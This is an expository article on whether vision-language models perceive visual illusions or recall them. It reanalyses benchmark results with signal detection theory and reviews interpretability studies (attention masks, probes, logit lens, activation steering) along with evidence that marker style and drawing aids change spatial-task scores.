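Watanabe calculates D from the normal and reversed images together, so a model that always says "top" scores 0.5, as does one that picks at random. A D above 0.5 means the answers tend to follow the fins, or whatever else causes the illusion. Haiku with thinking off gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after the truth, but its D was only 0.55, so its choice of side had little to do with the picture. Sonnet with thinking on had a D of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.96.

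The averages also combine very different results for different illusions. After being told the truth, Sonnet followed the illusion every time it named a side in the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. But neither model showed a reliable effect for the vertical-horizontal figure or the Jastrow figure, in which two identical curved shapes look different in size.

D cannot be used for illusions with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a still picture seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the percentage of illusion answers on the control images from the percentage on the illusion images. If a model answers "yes, it moves" equally often for both, the difference is zero, which means the feature that causes the illusion did not affect the answer.

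For each of five figures, at least one model failed this comparison with the control. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three notched discs, placed so that people see a triangle between them. In the control image, the notches face outward and the triangle disappears, but the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of calls. They also called the Fraser spiral's control a spiral, and said that the controls for two motion illusions, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, moved or shimmered. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they had named the illusion and its typical answer before replying. This suggests that the models answered by recognizing the illusions.

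For the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, both models said that the control image rotated, although people see it as still. On the illusion images, Sonnet with thinking on almost always named the direction of rotation that the pattern of light and dark predicts (D = 0.99 for the neutral question), while Haiku named the same direction whatever the picture showed. Sonnet's answers therefore depended on details of the drawing as well as on recognition of the figure.

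On the illusion images, the false fact in the prompt always named the side opposite the one favoured by the illusion. Even so, 81–87% of the answers that named a side chose the one favoured by the illusion. The control images, which contain no illusion, show how far each model follows such a statement. Sonnet named the stated side in about 84% of its side-naming answers on these images, so the illusion overrode a statement that it usually followed. Haiku's result is weaker evidence of the illusion's effect. With thinking off, Haiku tended to name the side that the prompt had not mentioned, apparently because it read "even so" as a contrast, and that habit alone would produce illusion answers on the illusion images.

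This persistence resembles impenetrability, but it does not show whether Sonnet is subject to the illusions or has learnt what people say about them. Anyone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion would say that one line looks longer, even after learning that the two are equal.

Even the near-perfect answers to the physical question may not show that a model compared the lines. In all of Watanabe's two-sided illusions, normal and reversed, the things to be compared were physically equal. The real 10% differences appeared only in control images, which had no fins. A model that recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and recalled that the lines are equal would have answered the physical question perfectly without comparing them. To rule this out, the evaluator needs figures that have both fins and unequal lines.

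### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on visual illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* Their benchmark, VI-Probe, released in January 2026, covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. Each original image has ten altered versions that actually change the feature in question, for example by making one line longer. Both the originals and the altered versions have matched controls.

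For the 11 size illusions, the benchmark asks whether two lengths or sizes are equal. The correct answer is "yes" for every original image and "no" for every altered one. The benchmark also asks whether the two are different, and gives credit only if the model answers both questions correctly.

Across all 27 illusions, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09%, but that average hides a large difference between them. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered images, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.5% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered images.

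GPT-5 often missed a real difference even in the controls, which were plain drawings without an illusion. It scored 96.6% on the original controls but only 52.2% on the altered ones. This drop of 44 points was about half its drop of 87 points on the illusion images. Sun and colleagues divide the illusion drop by the control drop, and take GPT-5's ratio of 1.97 to mean that memory had overridden vision. They read a ratio near 1, such as Claude Opus 4.1's, as competition between memory and vision.

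A low ratio can have different causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B had low ratios of 0.23 and 0.13, respectively. Sun and colleagues attribute Haiku's to its reliance on the picture and Qwen's to its weak vision. They can tell these cases apart only from the underlying scores, where Haiku averaged 73% on the controls and Qwen 43%.

Images that showed only the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure, without the lines, provide more direct evidence of recall. When asked whether the two black lines were equal, GPT-5 consistently said yes. It would make sense for the model to answer this way if it recognized the figure, but the test was not entirely fair because it required a yes-or-no answer, so the model could not say that the lines were missing.

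Sun and colleagues then tried to suppress recall by instructing the model, in the system prompt, to judge by "direct visual perception", set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, and check both "equal" and "not equal" against the image. They report the effect for the size illusions, where GPT-5's score fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals and rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on the altered images.

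Whether the instruction helped overall depends on how an evaluator combines the scores for original and altered images. If the two scores count equally, GPT-5's average falls by about 10 points, from 50.2% to 40.0%. If every image counts equally, the same answers give an average that rises by about 50 points, from 10.7% to 61.2%, because the altered images carry ten times the weight of the originals.

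Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from recalling a stored answer to analysing the picture, revealing a visual ability that recall had hidden. Its similar scores with the instruction on the altered illusions (66.0%) and the altered controls (65.4%) support this conclusion, because they suggest that the fins and other misleading elements no longer affected its answers. But it scored 100% on the original controls and only 14% on the original illusions. If the instruction had simply let the model compare sizes, it should have done well on the original illusions too.

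### Sensitivity or response criterion?

A simpler explanation is that the instruction changed which answer GPT-5 tended to give without making it better at telling equal sizes from unequal ones. Signal detection theory can help test this because it separates sensitivity from the response criterion.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example of two people with the same sensitivity who score 84% and 74% on a memory test for faces, only because the second is more willing to call a face familiar.

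For the size illusions, let H be the share of equal pairs that the model calls equal, and F the share of unequal pairs that it also calls equal. The formulas are the same as for the human detection task:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A d′ of zero means the model cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. A negative c means it leans towards answering "equal", and a positive c means it leans towards "not equal".

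Sun and colleagues did not calculate these measures, but their percentages are enough to approximate them. Without the instruction, GPT-5 answered correctly on 98.35% of the originals, so H is 0.9835. It answered correctly on 1.98% of the altered images, so F is 0.9802 if all its errors on those images were "equal" answers. The z values are 2.13 and 2.06, which give a d′ of 0.07 and a c of −2.1. With the instruction, H is 0.1405 and F is 0.3405. The z values are then −1.08 and −0.41, which give a d′ of −0.67 and a c of 0.7.

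The same calculation for four other models gives a similar picture:

| Model | d′ without instruction | d′ with instruction | c without instruction | c with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | −0.67 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini | −0.25 | 0.05 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

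Under the instruction, every model answered "not equal" more often, but none became much better at telling equal pairs from unequal ones. GPT-5 became worse, answering "equal" less often for equal pairs than for unequal ones. On these figures, its 64-point gain on the altered images and its losses on the originals both came from answering "not equal" more often.

These d′ values are approximate because the questions were scored in pairs. A model fails a pair if it gets both questions wrong or contradicts itself, for instance by answering "no" to both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" The values above treat every failed pair as two wrong answers. Counting contradictory pairs as half right would raise GPT-5's d′ with the instruction above zero if they made up more than a third of its failures. Sun and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5 contradicted itself with the instruction.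 Without it, GPT-5 did so on about 17% of pairs across all the illusions and controls, so the d′ of 0.07 may also be too low. Separate scores for each question would remove the uncertainty.

Contradictions are a bigger problem for the smallest models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B contradicted itself in 47% of pairs by giving the same answer to both questions. The instruction raised its scores by 26 points on the originals and 13 points on the altered images, but some or all of the gain could have come from fewer contradictions rather than better vision.

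The controls rule out the simplest version of the criterion explanation, in which the instruction made GPT-5 more inclined to answer "not equal" about any picture. On the size controls, GPT-5 called every equal pair equal with or without the instruction, and its score on the unequal pairs rose only from 59.9% to 65.4%. Its d′ was about 3 in both cases, after a standard correction that Wixted describes, which is needed because a rate of 100% has no finite z value. If the criterion had moved as far on the controls as it did on the illusions, GPT-5 would have called only about 40% of the equal controls equal. The instruction therefore changed GPT-5's preferred answer mainly for pictures that contained an illusion.

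This could happen in at least two ways. GPT-5 may have recognised the figures, associated them with the answer "equal", and avoided it because the prompt told it to ignore what it knew. Or it may have reported how the figures looked. Asking for "direct visual perception" is closer to asking "which looks longer?" than "which is longer?", and in the original illusions the two things look unequal to people. A person who followed the instruction literally might well answer "not equal" to the originals and get no credit.

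The second possibility leaves some room for Sun and colleagues' view that the instruction uncovered the model's vision, provided that this vision is itself subject to the illusions. A change in c does not rule this out, just as it would not in people. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers judging Müller-Lyer lines. They got similar values of d′ and c whether the fins changed the perceived lengths or only the observers' rule for answering "long".

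In people, a second task can help separate changes in perception from changes in decision-making. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) showed people a line, then asked them either to reproduce its length or to judge whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line. Participants learnt which task they had only after seeing the line. The researchers biased judgments towards "long" or "short" by adding fins to the line, punishing one kind of error more heavily, or showing one kind of line more often. All three changed the criterion, and the punishments had the largest effect. But only the fins changed the lengths that people reproduced, which suggests that the other two affected people's decisions but not how long the line looked to them.

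An evaluator could similarly ask a model to estimate the length of each line in pixels. If the instruction made GPT-5 say "not equal" but left its two estimates the same, the instruction would probably have changed only the choice of answer. If the estimates moved apart in the direction of the illusion, that would support the idea that the model sees the illusion, although a model that knew the illusion could also adjust its estimates to match.

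Other researchers have begun to apply these measures to AI systems. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses them to test whether models can tell if two photographs show the same individual animal, since a model that always says "yes" would score 50% without using the photographs. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that attempts to bias language models' judgments of texts mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. It concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. In one test, the prompt stated how common a class of text was, which shifted the answers of one version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, about twice as far with one wording as with another. Two models that are equally good at a task can therefore score differently on the same question because its wording gives them different criteria.

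Sun and colleagues' main results cover 15 models: three versions each of GPT-5 and Claude, two of Gemini 2.5, and seven Qwen models. Watanabe's two Claude models are newer, but neither study includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The older results are a poor guide to how those models would answer, because successive models from different developers have changed in different directions. On the size illusions, GPT-4o scored 70% on the original images and 21% on the altered ones, while GPT-5 scored 98% and 2%, which is closer to always answering "equal". Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 87% and 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 60% and 41%.

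## Where in the model an instruction takes effect

Test scores alone could not show whether Sun and colleagues' instruction changed what information GPT-5 extracted from the pictures or only made it more likely to give certain answers. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, researchers can look for the stage of processing where a change in wording takes effect. They can rule out some stages from the model's design alone.

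### From picture to answer

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, trace a picture through the encoder, projector and decoder. The encoder processes small patches of the picture, using information from all the patches to represent each one. The projector turns the encoder's output into image tokens, which the decoder processes together with the text tokens through several dozen layers. The activity at the last position determines the next word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this arrangement requires few changes to the language model.

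In this design, the encoder receives only the picture, so instructions in the prompt cannot change its output. Pylyshyn needed experiments to argue that beliefs cannot influence early vision in humans, but the encoder's independence from the prompt follows from how engineers connected the model's parts.

Text and picture meet in the decoder, through a process called attention, in which each position takes in information from others. A causal mask restricts this to earlier positions:

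attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V.

Q, K and V contain vectors computed from the activity at each position, and d is the number of entries in each K vector. Comparing Q with K determines how much weight one position gives to another, and V is the information that passes between them. The mask M is 0 for permitted positions and minus infinity for later ones, which gives later positions a weight of zero.

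A question placed after the image therefore cannot alter the image tokens at any layer and can only affect what later positions take from them. Text placed before the image, which usually includes the system prompt, can alter the image tokens. Sun and colleagues put their instruction in the system prompt, so it could have changed GPT-5's image tokens if GPT-5 has this design. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does.

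Some models use a different attention mask. *SimVLM* (2021) describes a model with two-way attention across the first part of its input, which contains the image and can contain text after it, so that text can change the image tokens. Google's Gemma 3 uses two-way attention only among the tokens of one image, so a later question still cannot change them.

### Moving the question

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured how much a question changes the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They used cosine similarity to compare each token's activity with its activity when the model received the image alone. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it, and the most affected tokens fell to 0.62. The 0.91 average is below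 1 because the system prompt still preceded the image. When the question appeared on both sides, the image tokens were identical to those with the question first, as the mask requires.

Four of the five open models tested scored lower when the question came before the image, even though this order let them process the image with the question already in view. The fifth, Gemma-3-27B, was unaffected. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 17.5 points lower with the question first, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to everything in that order.

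To find out why, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending directly to the question. When the question came last, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 5.6 points on 250 pairs of yes/no questions. When the question came first, blocking it did not lower accuracy, while blocking the image lowered it by 9.6 points. The early question had changed the image tokens, but the answer position hardly used the question itself. Repeating the question after the image restored the NaturalBench score to 35.0%.

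In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) moved the image instead, testing seven open models on six benchmarks. Zhang took each model's most probable option letter as its answer, without having the model generate any text.

| Position of the image | Answers that differ from image-first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | – | 70.8% |
| After the instruction, before the question | 4.2% | 70.9% |
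| After the question, before the options | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| After the options | 41.0% | 52.2% |

An instruction before the image made almost no difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the question and options came before the image, separating them from the answer. Training probably matters too, because these models learnt mostly from image-first examples, and putting the image last lowered accuracy by 10 points for the four Qwen models and 30 for the other three. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found image-first prompts more accurate across several datasets and model families.

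### Probes and the logit lens

Cosine similarity shows that image tokens have changed, but not what they contain. For that, researchers use linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on a model's internal activity. At each layer, a token is a list of several thousand numbers, h. The probe gives each number a weight and adds them up:

estimate = w·h + b.

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using pictures whose right answer they know, such as the angle of a line, and then test the probe on other pictures. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activity. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers also need to change the activity and see whether the model's answer changes.

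In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put a question before pictures of coloured shapes and trained probes on each shape's image tokens to tell whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes were near chance in the early layers but succeeded in the middle and late ones. They stayed at chance when the text before the image only described the shapes. The researchers then isolated the activity that marked a shape as relevant and added it to other shapes. For example, they added it to a blue cross in a picture with one green shape, and the model answered "2" when asked to count the green shapes. Such changes reversed about 60% of correct answers on counting and nearly all of them on two other tasks.

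The prompt can also strengthen particular features. "Focus on the shape of each object" strengthened the information about shape in the image tokens, and the equivalent prompt about colour strengthened the information about colour. This resembles attention in people, which Pylyshyn did not count as cognitive penetration.

A false statement before an image can make the image tokens slightly less useful for labeling what the image shows. Liu and colleagues used the image tokens of LLaVA-OneVision to label the parts of night-time highway photographs. Text that correctly described the setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while text that called it a city street in daytime lowered it to 62.1. A random sentence about croissants and tea left the score almost unchanged at 63.2, so the content of the text mattered.

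The logit lens is a way to read a provisional answer at each layer. At the final layer, the model multiplies its activity by a matrix W, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The lens applies the same step to the activity at an earlier layer, ℓ:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W h(ℓ)).

The result shows which word the model would rank highest if processing stopped at that layer. It is approximate because earlier layers may hold information in a form that only later layers turn into words.

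### The Watanabe Illusion

In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used both tools to trace an error through a model. Their picture shows a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. They asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom.

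They combined the two answers into an index that runs from 0 for a correct response to 10 for the largest possible error:

index = [(dot from top − 1) + (11 − dot from bottom)] / 2.

| | Dot from top | Dot from bottom | Second answer, recounted from top | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 | 4.91 |
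| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 | 7.78 |

Only six people chose the top dot, and the models chose it in 2 of 299 trials. The models were probably not recalling what people say about this figure. None of four models could name it in 80 attempts. The three commercial models usually or always named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa illusions.

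But the similarity to people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every possible error is in the same direction. Someone who picked dots at random would score 5 on the index, about the same as both Qwen models and Sonnet. Sonnet chose roughly the fourth dot from whichever end it was counting, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B roughly the fifth, so their answers may reflect a tendency to name certain numbers. Gemini and GPT-5.5 chose a more consistent location, but it was lower than the one people chose. The human error has independent support from a 1968 experiment, which found that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are.

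The researchers then trained probes on the output of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's encoder, using 68 pictures with lines at 17 angles. The probes recovered the angle to within 2.2 degrees on average, and the correct dot to within about two thirds of a dot. The model's answers to the original picture were wrong by 4.2 dots from the top and 5.6 from the bottom. The encoder's output evidently contained the line's angle, but not necessarily the correct dot, since the probe could learn from its training examples which angle goes with which dot. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers held out one picture at a time and left three others with the same angle in the training set.

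For the logit lens, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and measured each digit's probability at each of the decoder's 64 layers. With "The line would hit the", the correct answer, 1, became the most probable digit around layers 35 to 45, peaking at 40–50%. Its probability fell in later layers and ended at 4%, compared with 29% for 5. "The line would hit dot number" gave a similar pattern. With "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most probable digit and ended at 94%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model forms the correct answer but replaces it in its late layers when the task is worded as a visual judgment.

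That reading is plausible, but with only one picture tested, another is possible. The phrase "The topmost dot is the" leads naturally to "1" or "first" without any picture, so that prompt's result does not show that the model had followed the line. The early lead of 1 in the other two cases could also reflect a general preference for that digit. A line pointing to the sixth dot would distinguish these explanations, because 6 should lead in the middle layers if the model works out the answer there. The researchers recommend pictures in which the correct dot is near the middle of the column.

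They also tried to correct the error with instructions, asking Qwen2.5-VL-32B for the dot from the top 20 times with each of eight prompts.

| What the prompt added | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.45 |
| An irrelevant scene in a library | 5.55 |
| The name "Watanabe Illusion" | 5.35 |
| A statement that the image contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use the geometry | 5.20 |
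| An instruction to describe the line's slope first | 5.10 |
| A hint that such lines typically hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| The correct answer | 1.35 |

In another test, they added 390 short descriptions that told the model, for example, that it was a lyric poet or a savanna hunter, lived in dense fog or zero gravity, or was drinking coffee on a Sunday. The average answer stayed between 5.5 and 6.4 in every condition. Only stating the correct answer brought the response close to the truth, and the model may have just repeated it. By contrast, the Claude models in Watanabe's test of eight wordings kept giving illusion answers after the prompt stated the truth, but they were answering a question about appearance.

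Watanabe and colleagues compare this resistance to the way people keep seeing an illusion they know about. However, most of these prompts gave no information about where the line goes, so we would not expect them to change the answer even if knowledge can influence the process that produces it. For example, a poet persona doesn't favor a higher dot, nor does the information that the picture contains an unspecified illusion. The hint and the correct answer were relevant, and both moved the response in the direction they implied. Relevant information could therefore change the model's report, though the hint moved it by only 1.25 dots.

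The position of the added descriptions mattered more than their content. The average was 5.5 with no description and 5.5 to 5.8 with a description in the user's message, after the image. With a description in the system message, before the image, it was 6.2 to 6.4, even when the description was neutral, and the answers varied more. Text in the system message can alter the image tokens, but the experiment did not test whether that caused the shift.

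### Spatial facts that do not reach the answer

If the encoder represents a line's angle but the model still answers wrongly, the fault probably lies in the decoder. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tests for such faults in a wider set of spatial tasks. Its benchmark, also called Sophon, shows a pattern of blue dots and a red copy that a program has shifted, resized or rotated. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. The images contain no objects or scenes that would let a model guess the answer.

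People scored 84–94% on seven of the eight main task types, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 averaged 77–83%. Four small open models scored 47–52%, close to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation.

Probes on the image encoders identified the direction of the change in 83–85% of cases. They were nearly perfect for shifts and changes of size but reached only 57–78% for rotation. In the decoder, probes at the position that produces the answer distinguished left from right 80–86% of the time, even at the final layer. The models could also solve some of the problems without the picture. When LLaVA-NeXT received the dots' coordinates as text, its accuracy at judging whether two sets of dots were aligned along a line rose from 47% to 89%.

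The logit lens gave a different result from the probes. Words such as "left" and "right" were among the most probable answers, but the correct one ranked higher only 48–51% of the time, at every layer. Unlike in the Watanabe Illusion, no correct answer appeared midway for later layers to overwrite. The two methods can give different results because they measure the model's activity along different directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction that the probes used was 81–88 degrees from the one that separates "left" from "right" in the output, so only 3–16% of a difference along one direction appears along the other.

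Gazak and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 Sophon examples, making small adjustments to chosen layers. Adjusting only the early and middle layers of the decoder raised accuracy to 71–86%, which was 96–102% of the gain from adjusting all of them. Adjusting only the last layers produced at most 17% of that gain. When the training covered the whole model, the encoder probe results changed by less than a percentage point, so the improvement did not come from better encoding of the picture. These results locate the weakness in how the decoder prepares spatial information for the answer, although it is debatable whether such training reveals a capacity or creates one.

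The improvement was also narrow. After training only on ordinary grids, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 51% to 26% on direction questions about circular ones, because it kept answering with words such as "left". It was still at chance on rotation questions after training on another 1,000 examples, all of them about rotation. Using new colours for the dots lowered scores by 11–30 points in three of the four models.

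Even a strong model's score depended on the answer options. On one kind of resizing task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.8% when the prompt offered two suitable directions and 25.5% when it offered all six used in the benchmark. Part of the drop came from the scoring program, which took the last direction word in each reply as the answer.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested whether the prompt affects how spatial information reaches the answer. They asked ten open models which quarter of a picture contained an object, and followed the question with one of seven instructions, such as "Answer with only the letter" or "Let's think step by step". The instruction came after the picture and the word for the object, so the causal mask kept it from changing the model's activity at either. Any difference between prompts therefore had to arise later in the sequence.

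For each quarter, the researchers averaged the activity at the object's word. They then took the difference between two of these averages, for example top left and bottom right, and added five times that difference to the activity at that word. If the model uses this information, its answer should move towards the new quarter more often than after a random change of the same size.

With the letter-only instruction, this happened in all ten models, but only when the researchers made the change in the middle or later layers. The largest effect with this instruction was 33 percentage points, in Janus-Pro-7B. With "think step by step", the effect was below 1 point in eight of the ten models. When the instruction was to describe the object's location, the effect returned in all ten, ranging from 2 to 40 points.

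Wang and Xu say the step-by-step instruction suppresses the immediate route from the object's word to the answer. But their main measurement was of the letters' probabilities just before the model began to reason, when it was not about to name a letter. They therefore let three models write out their reasoning and measured the effect just before the models gave the letter. The change now raised the score of the intended letter in all three. In full replies with reasoning, it also reduced accuracy by 13–16 points in the models that had done reasonably well without the change. The spatial information seems to have reached the answer later, or by another route.

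The changes were also five times the natural difference between quarters, so they show that this activity can influence the answer, but not how much it normally does. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest effects on letter probabilities, yet the same kind of change did not reduce the accuracy of its full replies.

### Imagining, and not thinking about, an object

Experimenters can also hold some of a model's internal content fixed and vary the instructions around it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the activity associated with a word, such as "airplane", to Gemma-3-27B while it answered a question about a plain grey image. In the prompt, they told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked it what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was.

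In 35% of trials, the model named the word as a thought and did not report seeing it. In 23%, it reported seeing the object. The prompt included a sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image. When the researchers removed that sentence, the first figure fell to 10% and the second rose to 65%. The image and the injected activity stayed the same, so the sentence changed whether the model reported the same content as a thought or as something in the picture. It could not have changed the image tokens, because the prompt came after the image.

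A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether an instruction changes internal activity when the output stays the same. Gemma-3-27B was given a picture of one object and produced a fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The instructions told it either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. The researchers compared the model's activity during the sentence with the pattern associated with the other object's name. In the later layers, the match was closer under "imagine" than under "don't think" for 95–99% of 150 objects. Both instructions named the object, so naming it cannot by itself explain the difference. For an unrelated object, the match was closer under "imagine" 35–59% of the time.

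The sentence was the same under both instructions, so a score based on it would have missed the difference in the model's internal activity. An unchanged answer, like those Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave to most prompts about the Watanabe Illusion, is therefore poor evidence that an instruction had no effect inside the model. But the researchers measured the activity at the words of the sentence, not at the image tokens, so the difference does not show that the model registered the picture differently. It might reflect something like imagery, or only a greater readiness to mention the object.

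## How the drawing and description of a spatial task change the score

An evaluator who sets a spatial task has to draw the scene, point out the objects in it and describe where they are. Two evaluators can do this differently and still pose the same problem with the same answer. If a model's scores on the two versions differ, the difference must come from the presentation or from chance.

### Markers on a picture

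One task in BLINK, a widely used benchmark of visual perception, is to say which of two points in a photograph is closer to the camera. Labelled markers on the photograph show the two points. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on this depth task and on a matching task, which involves finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. Their standard marker was a small red circle with its label above it. They then redrew the markers in 16 other styles, varying the marker's colour, shape and size and the label's text and position.

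Changing the marker moved a model's accuracy by up to 21 percentage points on the same questions, and no style was best for every model. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging depth when the markers were red but lost to it when they were blue. Smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's score on the matching task by more than 10 points and moved it from third place to sixth.

In the depth task, a model has to find the markers and read their labels before it can compare depths. Marker size and label position generally affected the score more than marker colour or shape, which suggests that some errors came from finding or reading the markers rather than from judging distance.

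Chance also reshuffles the rankings, because BLINK has only about 100 questions per task. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark about ten times larger, drew 1,000 random samples of 100 questions from it, and ranked the models on each sample. The rankings varied widely even though the marker stayed the same. This is what we should expect from the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions:

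SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that gets half of them right and 3 points for one that gets 90% right. Hard benchmarks therefore need more questions than easy ones to rank models equally well.

One of the paper's examples of a manipulated ranking depends on very few answers. With larger label text, the small open model InternVL3-8B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on BLINK's depth task, 77.65% to 76.47%. These percentages fit a test of 85 questions, with InternVL3-8B gaining one correct answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro losing one. Square markers had a larger effect, lowering InternVL3-8B's score from 76.47% to 63.53%, which would be 11 fewer correct answers.

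### Separating the marker from the sample

Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to separate the effect of the marker from chance variation in which questions are sampled. A program picks N questions at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats. It calculates the model's accuracy on this selection with the standard marker and with an alternative, records the difference, and repeats this many times. An unusually easy selection raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the effect of the marker is statistically significant.

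Every model had at least one marker with a significant effect, but 16 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result 56% of the time even if no marker had any effect. The drops of more than 10 points on the larger benchmark are more convincing. If a marker changed the outcome on 10–40% of its 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be only 1 to 2 points.

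The paper also defines a ratio, R, to compare the two sources of variation:

R = average of Var(Δ) over the alternative markers / Var(A).

A is the accuracy with the standard marker, Δ is the paired difference for one alternative marker, and both variances are taken across the bootstrap selections. Feng and colleagues take an R of 1 or more to mean that changing the marker changes accuracy at least as much as drawing a new test set.

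But Var(Δ) measures how much the difference varies between selections, and a large difference can vary very little. Let b be the share of questions the model gets right only with the standard marker, and c the share it gets right only with the alternative. For a single alternative, the formula becomes

R = [b + c − (b − c)²] / [p(1 − p)].

Suppose the model scores 75% with the standard marker. If the new marker changes 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the score stays at 75% and R is 1.07. If it changes 10% from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the score falls to 65%, but R is only 0.48. R therefore reflects how many answers change, so evaluators also need the average difference to know whether the score moved. A larger test reduces sampling error but not R, because the number of questions cancels out of the formula.

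Feng and colleagues also saved the pictures at four levels of JPEG compression, most of which look the same to people. The models' rankings changed considerably on BLINK's depth task, but only one pair of models swapped places on MME, a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge. Since a single answer can change a model's rank on BLINK, we can't determine from the rankings alone how much compression affected accuracy.

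### Visual aids for an unchanged puzzle

Drawing a problem more clearly can raise scores much more than a new marker does. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on SPaRC, a set of puzzles in which the solver draws a path across a grid from a start to an exit. The path must obey rules given by symbols, such as passing through every dot or separating squares of different colours. The model answers with a list of coordinates. They drew the same 500 puzzles with different visual aids and also used an existing text version. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the three strongest models solved.

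| Version of the puzzle | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drawing | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Start and exit marked "S" and "E" | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 |
| Rows and columns numbered | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Both of these aids | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 |
| Coordinates in every cell | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Coordinates, with words for symbols | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 |
| Text only | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 |

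The largest model gained 34 points (95% confidence interval: 29 to 39), so it could evidently plan a valid path for many puzzles it had failed in the original drawing. Across all seven models, 11.8% of the paths drawn on the original puzzles had the right start and exit, compared with about 90% when every cell had its coordinates. In a separate test, the largest model had to list the contents of every cell. It mistook 38% of the exits for ordinary path on the original drawings but identified every exit when the drawing used words.

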